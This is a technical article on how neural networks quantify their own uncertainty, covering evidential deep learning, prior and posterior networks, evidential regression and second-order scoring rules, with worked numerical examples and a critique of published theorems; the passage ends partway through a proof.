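# How faithfully neural networks report their own ignorance: evidential, ensemble, Bayesian and conformal methods

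## What would it mean for a network to know what it does not know?

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning concerned with how far to trust a model's individual predictions. A neural network that classifies images normally outputs a probability for each possible label, but that output doesn't show when the probability is badly wrong. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of a test photograph that the image classifier EfficientNet mistook for a typewriter keyboard with 83% certainty. Several families of methods therefore add a second output that indicates how uncertain the probability itself is, given the training data.

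A single probability is not enough to show how much a forecaster knows. Suppose Anna has tossed a coin 10,000 times and counted 5,000 heads, while Ben has never seen it. Both put the chance of heads on the next toss at 50%, and their forecasts are equally good for a bet on that toss. After the coin comes up heads, Anna's forecast rises only to 50.005%. Ben's rises to 67%, if he started out treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely.

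Anna's remaining uncertainty is almost all aleatoric, meaning that it concerns the outcome and would remain even if she knew the coin's true probability exactly. Ben has this too, but he also has epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the true probability itself and comes from having too little data or knowledge. More tosses would reduce it. Some uncertainty is entirely epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A reader who knows no Swahili may be as unsure as before a coin toss, but checking a dictionary would remove the uncertainty.

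The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" come from older debates about what probability is. According to *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), "aleatoric" was associated with stable frequencies and "epistemic" with degrees of belief, until modellers adopted the terms to divide a model's total uncertainty into two parts. Uncertainty is aleatoric only relative to a fixed choice of inputs, outcomes and candidate models. In an example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, two classes overlap when a classifier sees only one feature of each case, so cases in the overlap look random. Adding a second feature separates the classes, which shows that the apparent randomness came from missing information.

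"50% heads" is a first-order prediction, a probability distribution over outcomes. It cannot represent the difference between Anna and Ben. The statistician Ronald Fisher remarked that not knowing the chances and knowing them to be equal are "two quite different states of knowledge". A second-order prediction can represent this difference. It is a probability distribution over first-order predictions, usually written Q, and its spread expresses the epistemic uncertainty. For the coin, Q distributes probability over the possible values of θ, the chance of heads, from 0 to 1.

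With two outcomes, Q is usually a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^(α−1) · (1−θ)^(β−1). Its mean is α/(α+β), and for a given mean the distribution narrows as α+β grows. The two positive parameters behave like counts, with each head adding one to α and each tail adding one to β. Ben's state is Beta(1, 1), which is flat over the whole range. If Anna started from the same state, she is now at Beta(5001, 5001). Her 95% range is 0.49 to 0.51, while Ben's is 0.025 to 0.975. The Dirichlet distribution extends this to more classes, with one positive parameter for each. Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) and Dirichlet(100, 100, 100) both give every class an average probability of one third, but the second is more concentrated around that average. Evidential deep learning trains a network to output these parameters directly.

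### Scoring a probability against an outcome

No one observes θ. A training set holds only inputs and labels, the equivalent of heads and tails, yet networks learn usable probabilities from it because of the loss, the penalty that training tries to make small. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier, in 1950, with first looking for a penalty that forecasters could not lower by misreporting their beliefs. McCarthy stated the idea in its modern form in 1956. A loss is a proper scoring rule if its expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports what she believes, and strictly proper if no other report does as well.

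Brier's own score for a yes-or-no event is (q − y)², where q is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true probability is p, the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster controls only the first term of the second line, which is zero exactly when q = p. The remaining term, p(1 − p), comes from aleatoric uncertainty and is the same whatever the forecaster reports. With p = 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.25 for reporting either 0.9 or 0.5. For several classes, the Brier score adds up the squared gaps over all of them.

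Log loss, the other standard choice, is −log of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. It is also strictly proper. If an event's true probability is 0.7, a forecaster who says 0.7 has an average loss of 0.88 bits (using logarithms to base 2), while one who says 0.9 has an average loss of 1.10 bits. If an event that the forecaster called impossible happens, the loss is infinite.

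A plausible-looking loss can train a network to overstate its confidence. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) considers one that, with two outcomes, equals the probability the network gave to the outcome that did not occur. If the true probability of an outcome is 0.7, predicting 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.42, while predicting 1 gives only 0.30.

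### Putting a number on the spread

A second-order prediction is a distribution, but users mostly want one number from it. Suppose five networks, or five draws from a single Q, give one input the probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Their mean is 0.7. Their variance, the average squared distance from that mean, is (0.04 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.04)/5 = 0.02. If all five predictions were 0.7, the mean would be the same but the variance would be zero.

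The other common measure is mutual information, which is based on Shannon entropy. For a yes-or-no event, entropy ranges from 0 bits when the outcome is certain to 1 bit when its probability is 50%. Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction, which represents total uncertainty, minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, which represents the aleatoric part. For the five scattered predictions, that is 0.88 − 0.81, or about 0.07 bits. For five predictions of 0.7, the two terms are equal, so the mutual information is 0.

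| Second-order prediction | Mean | Variance | Entropy of the average (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 five times | 0.7 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Ben, Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.083 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Anna, Beta(5001, 5001) | 0.5 | 0.000025 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00007 |

Both measures put Ben far above Anna, as they should. But Ben's row is odd, because the formula counts 0.72 of his 1 bit as aleatoric even though he knows nothing about the coin, which might have two heads. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) explain in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the average entropy is only the model's estimate of the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data, and that this estimate can be far off when data are scarce. Researchers disagree about how well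 either measure captures ignorance, and some use neither. In *Position*, Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) list work that equates epistemic uncertainty with the number of plausible models, disagreement among models, or a scarcity of training data near the input.

### Three meanings of "faithful"

Papers on this subject often ask whether a network represents its epistemic uncertainty "faithfully", and they do not all ask the same thing.

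In one sense, a report is faithful if it matches the learner's belief, meaning that the learner holds some second-order distribution Q over the outcome probabilities θ and reports exactly Q. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) uses the word in this sense, which it carries over from first-order forecasting, where a strictly proper scoring rule encourages the forecaster "to quote her true belief" (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). A human forecaster has beliefs to compare with her report, but a trained network has only weights and outputs, with no separate opinion about θ to compare with its output. This meaning therefore works best as a condition on the loss, namely that a learner that did hold Q would get the lowest expected loss by reporting Q.

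Being faithful to error, by contrast, depends on the world. The stated spread should match how far the prediction tends to lie from the true probability. Suppose a third forecaster, Carla, trusts the mint and sincerely reports Beta(5001, 5001) for a coin that in fact lands heads nine times in ten. Her report matches her belief but is useless as a guide to her error. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue more generally that a model's uncertainty alone is not a reliable sign of whether to trust the model, and that only outside evidence can settle the question.

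*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) tests this meaning by requiring the stated variance to equal the average squared distance between the predictions drawn from Q and the frequency of the event in cases that receive the same Q. For the five scattered predictions above, if the event happens in 70% of such cases, the average squared distance is 0.02, as stated. If it happens in 50%, the average is 0.06, three times the stated variance. But the average squared distance always equals the variance plus the squared error of the mean, so a network passes whenever its mean is right, however wide the spread. Someone who announced Beta(1, 1) for every fair coin would pass, no matter how many tosses they had seen. A stricter test would measure the distance between the network's actual prediction and the true probability, which requires simulated data, where the experimenter sets the true probability.

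The weakest meaning is faithfulness in ranking, which requires only that unfamiliar inputs receive higher uncertainty than familiar ones. The size of the numbers doesn't matter, since multiplying every reported uncertainty by a thousand would leave the ranking unchanged. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, observe that popular uses of these methods, such as spotting out-of-distribution inputs (those from a different source than the training data), need only such relative values. Good results on these tasks are therefore not evidence of faithfulness in either of the stronger senses. Shen and Wornell (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, go further and argue that evidential methods are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, which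 succeed at such tasks despite poor uncertainty estimates.

Even the ranking can fail. Aldomà and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on images of which one in five showed a house number instead. Mutual information was not systematically higher for the house numbers than for the animals and vehicles.

### Two minimal demands

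Bengs and colleagues (2022) propose two minimal requirements that any method should meet before we ask whether its uncertainty is exactly the right size. They state them for the coin, where the learner sees N independent tosses and outputs the Q with the lowest total loss on them. First, the uncertainty of this Q, measured by its entropy for example, must never rise on average as N grows, and must fall at some point. Second, as N grows without limit, Q must converge to a distribution with all its weight on the true probability.

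The first demand includes "on average" because a surprising result can rightly make someone less sure. Someone who starts from Beta(1, 1) and sees nine heads in a row holds Beta(10, 1), with a variance of 0.0069. If the next toss is a tail, she moves to Beta(10, 2), and the variance rises to 0.0107. Averaged over the tosses that could occur, her variance still falls. With equal numbers of heads and tails, it is 0.019 after 10 tosses, 0.0024 after 100 and 0.000025 after 10,000. Ordinary Bayesian updating, which combines a starting distribution (the prior) with the data, meets both demands here.

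Some bad reports would also satisfy both conditions, because neither fixes how fast the uncertainty must fall. A forecaster who recorded only every hundredth toss would satisfy them, yet would be about ten times less precise than Anna after 10,000 tosses. The conditions also apply only to repeated tosses of one coin, which for a network correspond to a single input with many labels. They don't address inputs that the training data don't cover.

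### Why the data contain no correct answer

A predicted label can be checked against the observed one, such as a coin landing heads. A first-order prediction can be compared with the true probability θ*, which is hidden but can be estimated from observed frequencies. Bengs and colleagues set out these levels side by side and leave the entry for the second-order prediction blank. To estimate Q in the usual statistical way, a learner would need a sample of probabilities drawn from it, such as 0.48, 0.61 and 0.35. Such a sample cannot exist, because the coin has one fixed θ*. Most real problems provide at most one label for any given input, so even the first-order probability can be estimated only by assuming that similar inputs have similar probabilities.

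Labels cannot show whether Q has the right spread, because the chance of heads that Q implies for a single toss is just the mean of Q. Anna and Ben therefore expect the same thing from the next toss, and its result cannot show that either of them had the better spread. A full inspection of the coin would not show this either. It would reveal θ*, but both Anna's narrow distribution and Ben's flat one were reasonable before anyone knew it.

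They differ in the tosses they have seen and the assumptions they started with. A learning algorithm's epistemic uncertainty also depends on its data and assumptions. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe a learner that must separate two classes by drawing a rectangle around one of them. If the sides must be parallel to the axes, all the rectangles that fit the training data agree on certain new points. If tilted rectangles are also allowed, the rectangles that fit the same data no longer all agree on those points. Epistemic uncertainty has increased because there are more candidate answers.

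Bengs and colleagues suspect from this that learning at the second level has to be Bayesian, with a prior that affects the answer. Jürgens and colleagues fill the gap with a substitute, the distribution of first-order predictions that results from retraining on fresh datasets of the same size. They do not present it as the true epistemic uncertainty, since it changes with the choice of network, loss and training procedure. Hüllermeier's talk *On the Challenge of Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024), which drew on this work, left open whether anything more objective is available.

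## How are evidential networks trained to state their own uncertainty?

Evidential deep learning trains a network to output a second-order prediction by minimising a loss on ordinary labels, even though labelled data contain no examples of such predictions. Its main attraction is speed, because the network outputs the parameters of Q in a single run, or forward pass. Other methods must make many predictions to obtain a spread. An ensemble runs several separately trained networks on the same input. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values, so users draw many sets of weights and run the network once with each. Dropout approximates this with less computation by switching off random parts of one network on each run, but still needs several runs.

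*Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019) compares prediction times on a small dataset of Boston house prices. An evidential prediction took 0.85 milliseconds, compared with 3.35 for an ensemble of five networks and 3.24 for five dropout runs, even though the five runs went in parallel. An ensemble also requires training and storing every member network.

An ensemble's predictions for one photograph are a few samples from an implicit distribution over predictions. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, proposed training a single network to output that distribution explicitly. This also promised more control. Designers of a Bayesian network can only hope that its predictions will vary widely on unfamiliar inputs, whereas a loss on the output distribution Q can train the network to spread its predictions on those inputs.

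### From logits to a Dirichlet distribution

An ordinary classifier computes a number for each class, called a logit, which can be positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. An evidential classifier turns each logit into a non-negative amount of evidence for its class. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) does this with the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Adding 1 to each amount of evidence gives the parameters α of a Dirichlet distribution. Dividing each parameter by their sum, S, gives the predicted probability of its class, and S indicates how much evidence there is.

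If a network classifies a photograph as a cat, a dog or a fox and its logits are 7, 2 and −1, the evidence is 7, 2 and 0, so α is (8, 3, 1) and S is 12. Dividing α by S gives probabilities of 67%, 25% and 8%. Sensoy and colleagues define the uncertainty as K/S, where K is the number of classes, which is 3/12, or 0.25, in this example. The remaining 0.75 is "belief", of which 7/12 goes to cat and 2/12 to dog. They took this scheme from subjective logic, a formal theory of opinions. When there is no evidence for any class, the network outputs (1, 1, 1), a flat distribution with an uncertainty of 1, which they interpret as "I do not know".

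*A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) distinguishes four cases for a three-class problem, depending on whether one class dominates and whether the network is certain. The table illustrates them with the classes cat, dog and fox.

| Case | α | Prediction | S | Uncertainty (3/S) | Standard deviation of the cat probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant and certain | (80, 30, 10) | 0.67, 0.25, 0.08 | 120 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
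| Dominant and uncertain | (8, 3, 1) | 0.67, 0.25, 0.08 | 12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Balanced and certain | (40, 40, 40) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 120 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| Balanced and uncertain | (1, 1, 1) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3 | 1 | 0.24 |

An ordinary classifier gives the same output in both balanced cases. The first might be a blurred photograph of a kind that appears often in the training data, under all three labels. The second might be a photograph of a lorry, which fits none of them.

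Malinin and Gales use the exponential function instead of ReLU and do not add 1. Each parameter divided by the sum S is then exactly the softmax probability, so any ordinary classifier can be read as outputting a Dirichlet distribution. But its S is arbitrary, because adding the same constant to every logit multiplies all the parameters by the same factor, which changes S but not the prediction or the usual training loss. Training needs a different loss to make S meaningful.

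### Averaging inside or outside the loss

Any such loss has to compare a whole distribution Q with one observed label. Jürgens and colleagues separate two ways of doing this. If L is an ordinary loss, such as the Brier score or log loss, y is the label and θ is a first-order prediction drawn from Q, the two are

inner: L(y, average of θ)
outer: average of L(y, θ).

Inner averaging takes the mean of Q and scores that single prediction. Outer averaging scores every first-order prediction in the support of Q, then averages the scores, weighted by Q.

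Suppose the photograph shows a cat and the network outputs (8, 3, 1). The inner Brier score is (1 − 0.67)² + 0.25² + 0.08², or 0.181. The outer score adds the variances of the three probabilities, which total 0.037, to give 0.218. If the network outputs (80, 30, 10) instead, the inner score stays at 0.181, because the mean has not changed, but the outer score falls to 0.185. For a given mean, then, the amount of evidence does not affect the inner score, but more evidence always lowers the outer one. Most methods therefore add a penalty, weighted by the regularisation strength λ, that pulls Q towards a flat distribution.

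Jürgens and colleagues sort 16 methods this way. Ten average outside the loss, mostly for classification, and six average inside it, five of them for regression.

### Penalising misleading evidence

Sensoy and colleagues considered three losses for their classifier. The inner log loss is log S − log α for the correct class. The outer log loss has the same form, with the digamma function, a close relative of the logarithm, in place of the log. In their trials both produced excessive belief and less stable training than the outer Brier score, so they chose the latter, and left the reasons to future work. For each class k it adds

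(y_k − α_k/S)² + α_k(S − α_k)/(S²(S + 1)),

where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term is the squared error of the mean prediction and the second is its variance under Q.

They prove that the error term is larger than the variance term for every class, and argue that training therefore prioritizes fitting the labels over narrowing the distribution. They also prove that the total error falls when the correct class gains evidence, or when the wrong class with the most evidence loses some.

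The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are identical. Before computing it, Sensoy and colleagues remove the evidence for the correct class, so that the penalty applies only to misleading evidence. If the photograph shows a cat, (8, 3, 1) becomes (1, 3, 1), and its divergence from the flat (1, 1, 1) is 0.63. If it shows a dog, (8, 3, 1) becomes (8, 1, 1), and the divergence rises to 1.93 because there is more evidence for the wrong class. The penalty is intended to make the network output little evidence for any class when it cannot classify an example.

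A heavy penalty at the start of training could push every difficult example to the flat distribution before the network had learned to classify it. Sensoy and colleagues therefore raise the penalty's weight, λ, by 0.1 with each pass through the training data, up to a maximum of 1.

Sensoy and colleagues' best-known illustration is a handwritten "1" that they rotate step by step. A standard network, trained on upright digits, confidently labels it a 2 at angles between 60 and 100 degrees and a 5 between 110 and 130. The evidential network's class probabilities drop sharply beyond about 50 degrees and its uncertainty rises. Its accuracy is 99.3% on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, compared with 99.4% for the standard network, and climbs towards 100% as it rejects more of its uncertain predictions. Sensoy and colleagues claimed "unprecedented success" in detecting out-of-distribution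 inputs, along with resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors.

### Showing the network unfamiliar inputs

Sensoy and colleagues train without out-of-distribution inputs, so high uncertainty on them has to emerge as a by-product. Malinin and Gales train their prior networks for it directly, using the ordinary labelled dataset and a second one that stands in for all unfamiliar inputs. Each example has a target Dirichlet distribution, and the loss is the KL divergence between that target and the network's output. The target is flat, (1, 1, 1), for unfamiliar examples and concentrated on the correct class for labelled ones.

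"Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks" treats the mismatch between training and test data as a separate source of uncertainty, called "distributional uncertainty". Earlier methods had merged it either with noise in the labels or with uncertainty about the network's weights. The paper tests a small network trained on three overlapping clusters of points. The entropy of the network's average prediction was high both where the clusters overlapped and far from all three, so it could not separate ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. The entropy of the Dirichlet distribution was low across the training region and high outside it.

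Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, choose the concentrated targets by hand, typically adding 100 to the parameter of the labelled class. A photograph labelled "cat" has the target (101, 1, 1).

The original version of the loss worked poorly on ambiguous inputs. Suppose that half of the photographs of a certain blurry kind are labelled "cat" and half "dog". The targets are then (101, 1, 1) half of the time and (1, 101, 1) the other half. KL divergence is not symmetric, and the 2018 paper used the divergence from the target to the network's output. That direction heavily penalises an output that gives little probability to any region where a target has a lot. The network therefore has to cover both peaks, and a single Dirichlet distribution can do that only by spreading out, which makes an ambiguous but familiar input look unfamiliar.

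The 2019 paper reverses the direction. The best output is then the Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are the average of the targets' parameters, here (51, 51, 1), which is concentrated halfway between cat and dog. On CIFAR-10, the reversal reduced the error rate from 14.7% to 7.5%, compared with 8.0% for a standard network and 6.6% for an ensemble of five. It also made training possible on datasets with 100 classes or more. Malinin and Gales warn that a poor choice of unfamiliar examples can still limit detection on complex datasets.

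An ensemble can supply the targets instead. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020), which extends the approach from classes to numerical outcomes, describes training a prior network on an ensemble's predictions so that the single network preserves their diversity. This removes the need for hand-set numbers but again requires training an ensemble.

### Deriving evidence from a density

Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) object in *Posterior Network* that no dataset can represent everything outside the training distribution, and that users rarely know in advance what unfamiliar inputs will look like. They also point out that the total evidence a prior network assigns across all possible inputs has no limit and can greatly exceed the number of training examples. An input unlike any in either training set may therefore receive a very large S.

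Their posterior network takes its evidence from an estimate of how common similar training examples are. It works in three steps:

1. An encoder, which can be any standard network, compresses the input into a short list of numbers, its position in a "latent space".
2. For each class, a normalising flow estimates how densely that class's training examples fill the space around this position. A normalising flow is a trainable model that bends a simple distribution into a complicated one while keeping the total probability at 1.
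3. The network multiplies each density by the number of training examples in the class, and adds 1 to obtain α.

With 1,000 training photographs of each animal, densities of 0.05 for cat, 0.002 for dog and 0 for fox would give an output of (51, 3, 1). A photograph that lands in an empty part of the space has densities close to zero, so its output is close to (1, 1, 1). Since each density integrates to 1, the evidence for each class integrates to 1,000 over the whole space, so placing more evidence near the training examples leaves less for everywhere else. This is how the method aims to produce high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs without training on any.

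Training minimises the outer log loss minus λ times the entropy of Q, with λ set to 0.00001. When Charpentier and colleagues removed the flows from a network trained on tabular measurements, its accuracy fell from 98% to 55%. In the simplest version, the flows add only about 80 parameters per class.

Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, simplified the design. One flow supplies the total evidence n, and a separate output supplies the class probabilities. The final prediction is a weighted average of those probabilities, with weight n, and a default prediction with its own weight. With three classes, the default gives each class one third and has a weight of 3. If the network outputs 90% cat and 10% dog, the final probability of cat is 84% when n is 27, but only 38% when n is 0.3. The same scheme works for numerical outcomes and for counts, such as the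 number of bicycles rented in an hour.

According to a theorem about this version, if the encoder uses ReLU functions and meets some mild technical conditions, the evidence for almost any input approaches zero as the input is scaled up without limit. The theorem doesn't cover inputs at moderate distances, or unfamiliar inputs that the encoder maps to a familiar position. The paper acknowledges the second problem, which arises because the latent space keeps only features that help with the task. For example, a network trained to classify shapes would probably fail to detect an object's unusual colour.

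The classification losses have much in common, although their motivations differ. Shen, Wornell and colleagues prove that the posterior-network loss is equivalent to the reversed prior-network loss without its out-of-distribution part. A penalty weight of λ corresponds to adding 1/λ to the labelled class in a hand-set target, so a weight of 0.01 matches the 100 that Malinin and Gales typically add. The two methods differ mainly in their use of out-of-distribution examples and in how the network computes α.

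### Evidence for a numerical prediction

In regression the outcome is a number, such as the distance in metres from a camera to a point in a room. A common approach is to predict a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², which describes the noise in the outcome but not how well the network can estimate μ and σ² themselves. Amini and colleagues place a second-order distribution over both. They use the normal-inverse-gamma distribution, which plays the role that the Dirichlet distribution plays for classes. It has four parameters, and the network has one output for each:

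- γ is the prediction, the average value of μ.
- ν acts as the number of observations behind the estimate of μ.
- α governs how precisely the network states σ², and must exceed 1.
- β sets the scale of σ².

These parameters give an aleatoric variance, β/(α − 1), which is the average of σ², and an epistemic variance, β/(ν(α − 1)), which is the variance of μ. The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν, just as the variance of an average shrinks as the number of measurements grows.

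Suppose the network outputs γ = 3, ν = 4, α = 3 and β = 0.08 for one point in the room. It predicts a distance of 3 metres. The aleatoric variance is 0.04, a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, and the epistemic variance is 0.01, a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The epistemic standard deviation would be 2 centimetres if ν were 100.

The first part of the loss uses inner averaging. Averaging the normal distributions over all the values of μ and σ² that Q allows gives a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal. It is centred on γ, with squared scale β(1 + ν)/(να) and 2α degrees of freedom. The tails get lighter as the degrees of freedom increase. In the example, the squared scale is 0.033 and there are 6 degrees of freedom, so the total variance is 0.05, which equals the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic parts. This part of the loss is the negative logarithm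 of the curve's height at the observed distance.

A Student-t distribution has only three parameters, so this part of the loss cannot fix all four outputs. The second part is a penalty on evidence that accompanies errors:

λ · |y − γ| · (2ν + α).

If the true distance is 3.5 metres, the error is 0.5 and the penalty is 5.5λ (0.5 × 11 × λ). With ν = 100, it would be 101.5λ. A perfect prediction incurs no penalty, however large the evidence total. The natural counterpart of the classification penalty would be the KL divergence from a distribution with no evidence, but that is undefined here, so Amini and colleagues designed this term instead. They devised the total 2ν + α as a count of evidence, whereas Jürgens and colleagues, following standard Bayesian texts, count ν for the mean and 2α for the variance.

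In a first test, the network learned a noisy cubic curve from inputs between −4 and 4. Its epistemic uncertainty was low in that range and grew from 4 to 6 and from −4 to −6, where the network had seen no data. On nine standard regression datasets, its log loss was the best or statistically tied for best. Amini and colleagues then trained a larger network on more than 27,000 indoor images to estimate the distance of every pixel. To measure calibration, they checked whether, for example, 90% of the true distances fell inside the network's 90% intervals. The average calibration error was 0.033, compared with 0.048 for an ensemble and 0.126 for dropout. Uncertainty also rose on outdoor driving scenes, and it increased with the error as they added adversarial noise.

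These are good results for a single forward pass, but they depend on λ. Amini and colleagues report that the network is overconfident when λ is zero and that its uncertainty is inflated when λ is too high. They list the need to tune λ as one of the method's main limitations.

### Uses and variants in 2025

These methods have spread well beyond image classification because they need little computation and had strong early results. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (2024) presents evidential regression and dropout as ways to estimate the uncertainty of predictions about molecules and materials. According to Jürgens and colleagues, many papers also claim state-of-the-art results in active learning, where a model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next.

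Practitioners combine parts of different evidential methods. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), a comparison of uncertainty methods for yes-or-no classification, credits its evidential method to Sensoy and colleagues but uses the outer log loss that they rejected. It also replaces ReLU with softplus, a smooth function that is always positive.

The choice of function affects whether the network learns at all. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, found that an evidential network with ReLU and the outer Brier score reached only about 36% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, nearly 40 points below a standard softmax network. They traced the gap to training examples for which the network outputs no evidence. If all the logits for a photograph are negative, ReLU turns them all into zero, and small changes to them still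 give zero. The gradient of the loss is then zero, so the network learns nothing from that photograph. Softplus and the exponential function cause a weaker form of this problem, because their slopes also shrink towards zero as the evidence does.

Pandey and colleagues add a loss term that keeps increasing the evidence for the correct class on such examples. They apply the resulting models to standard image classification, to few-shot classification, where each new class has only a few labelled examples, and to blind face restoration, which reconstructs a clear portrait from a damaged one without information about how it was damaged.

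## Can any loss function reward an honest second-order prediction?

The evidential losses described so far produce a sensible spread only with a hand-set penalty or target. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any loss could do better and looked for a second-order counterpart of the proper scoring rule.

A second-order loss L(R, y) depends on a reported distribution R and one observed label y. Before seeing the label, a forecaster with belief Q can calculate her expected loss by imagining drawing a probability θ from Q, then a label with that probability, and averaging L(R, y) over both draws. Bengs and colleagues call this expected loss a second-order scoring rule. The rule is proper if, for every belief Q, no report has a lower expected loss than Q itself, and strictly proper if every other report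 has a higher one.

### Only the mean of the belief matters

Once a forecaster has chosen her report R for a coin, L(R, heads) and L(R, tails) are two fixed numbers. If the chance of heads is θ, her expected loss is θ · L(R, heads) + (1 − θ) · L(R, tails). Averaging over all the values of θ in her belief just replaces θ with its mean, m:

expected loss = m · L(R, heads) + (1 − m) · L(R, tails).

The expected loss therefore doesn't depend on the spread of Q. Ben, who has never seen the coin, holds the flat Beta(1, 1), with a mean of 0.5. Suppose another forecaster, Dora, is certain that the coin is fair, so her mean is also 0.5. She and Ben expect the same loss from any report. The table shows this for the outer Brier score without a penalty, which is the squared error of the reported mean plus the reported variance.

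| Report | Loss if heads | Loss if tails | Loss Dora expects | Loss Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0.5 (Dora's belief) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Beta(1, 1) (Ben's belief) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Certainly 0.7 | 0.090 | 0.490 | 0.290 | 0.290 |
| Beta(7, 3) | 0.109 | 0.509 | 0.309 | 0.309 |

Under this loss, Ben does best by claiming a certainty he doesn't have. A penalty changes the best report for both Ben and Dora. Under the reversed prior-network loss, with 100 added to the labelled class, they both minimise their expected loss by reporting Beta(51, 51), which neither of them believes.

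No other loss can separate them. Strict propriety would require Ben to expect a lower loss from the flat report than from "certainly 0.5", and Dora to expect a higher one. Since their expected losses are identical for every report, the two requirements cannot both hold. This is true of any loss that depends only on the report and a single label, whatever its form and whether or not it is continuous. At best, such a loss is weakly proper, with Ben's honest report tying with Dora's.

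The same holds for more classes, with the average of the class probabilities in place of m, and for numerical outcomes. Suppose one forecaster is sure that a distance measurement follows a normal distribution with mean 3 metres and variance 0.05. Another is sure that the distribution is normal with variance 0.04 but is unsure of its mean, and her belief about the mean is normal, centred on 3 metres with variance 0.01. Both predict the same normal distribution for the next measurement, with variance 0.05, so no loss on that measurement can reward each of them for reporting what she believes.

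Bengs and colleagues use the formula for the expected loss in their own proof for two classes, but for a different purpose. They also carry over a general recipe from first-order forecasting that builds each strictly proper loss from a strictly concave function of the belief. By the argument above, no loss fits the strict version of that recipe. They credit Whitcomb and Benson with noticing a similar problem for one particular score in 1996, but say the pair did not study the general question.

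If someone could observe the coin's θ directly, the problem would disappear, because θ would be an ordinary outcome and log loss on the density each forecaster gave it would be strictly proper. At θ = 0.5, the density of Anna's Beta(5001, 5001) is about 80 and that of Ben's flat distribution is 1, so she would score far better than Ben there, but far worse at θ = 0.6. According to Bengs and colleagues, in 1971 Murphy and von Holstein studied scores of this type, which compare Q with a probability. Several labels for the same input would also help, because the expected loss could then depend on more than the mean of Q.

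### Checking the published theorems

Bengs and colleagues took another route and stated a stronger conclusion, that large classes of losses are not proper even in the weak sense. Their Theorem 5.1, on classification, covers a loss that meets either of two conditions:

- Case (i): the loss is almost continuous in the report, and one report has a lower loss than another on a given label exactly when its mean gives that label a higher probability.
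- Case (ii): for some label, one report has a lower loss than another even though its mean gives the label a lower probability. A further inequality limits how differently the loss treats mistakes on different classes.

Case (i) is meant to generalise evidential losses whose penalty is too weak, and case (ii) those whose penalty is too strong. Theorem 5.2 makes parallel claims about regression, and its case (i) compares reports by how close their means are to the outcome.

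As printed, case (i) is false in both theorems. For two classes, a counterexample is the Brier score of the mean, (r − y)², where r is the reported mean probability of heads and y is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. This loss is continuous, and it is lower exactly when the reported mean gives the observed label a higher probability, so it meets the condition. But its expected value is lowest when r equals the believed mean, which is true of every honest report, so the loss is proper. For three or more classes, the log loss of the mean is a counterexample, since the paper's definition of a scoring rule allows infinite losses.

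The proof goes wrong where it compares an honest report Q with the report "certainly tails", written here as T. It chooses a belief whose mean q is above zero but satisfies

q < 1 / (1 + A/B), where
A = L(T, heads) − L(Q, heads)
B = L(Q, tails) − L(T, tails).

For such a belief, T would have a lower expected loss than the truth. Bengs and colleagues argue that continuity makes the choice possible. For the Brier score of the mean, however,

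A = 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q²
B = q² − 0 = q²
1 / (1 + A/B) = q²/(2q) = q/2.

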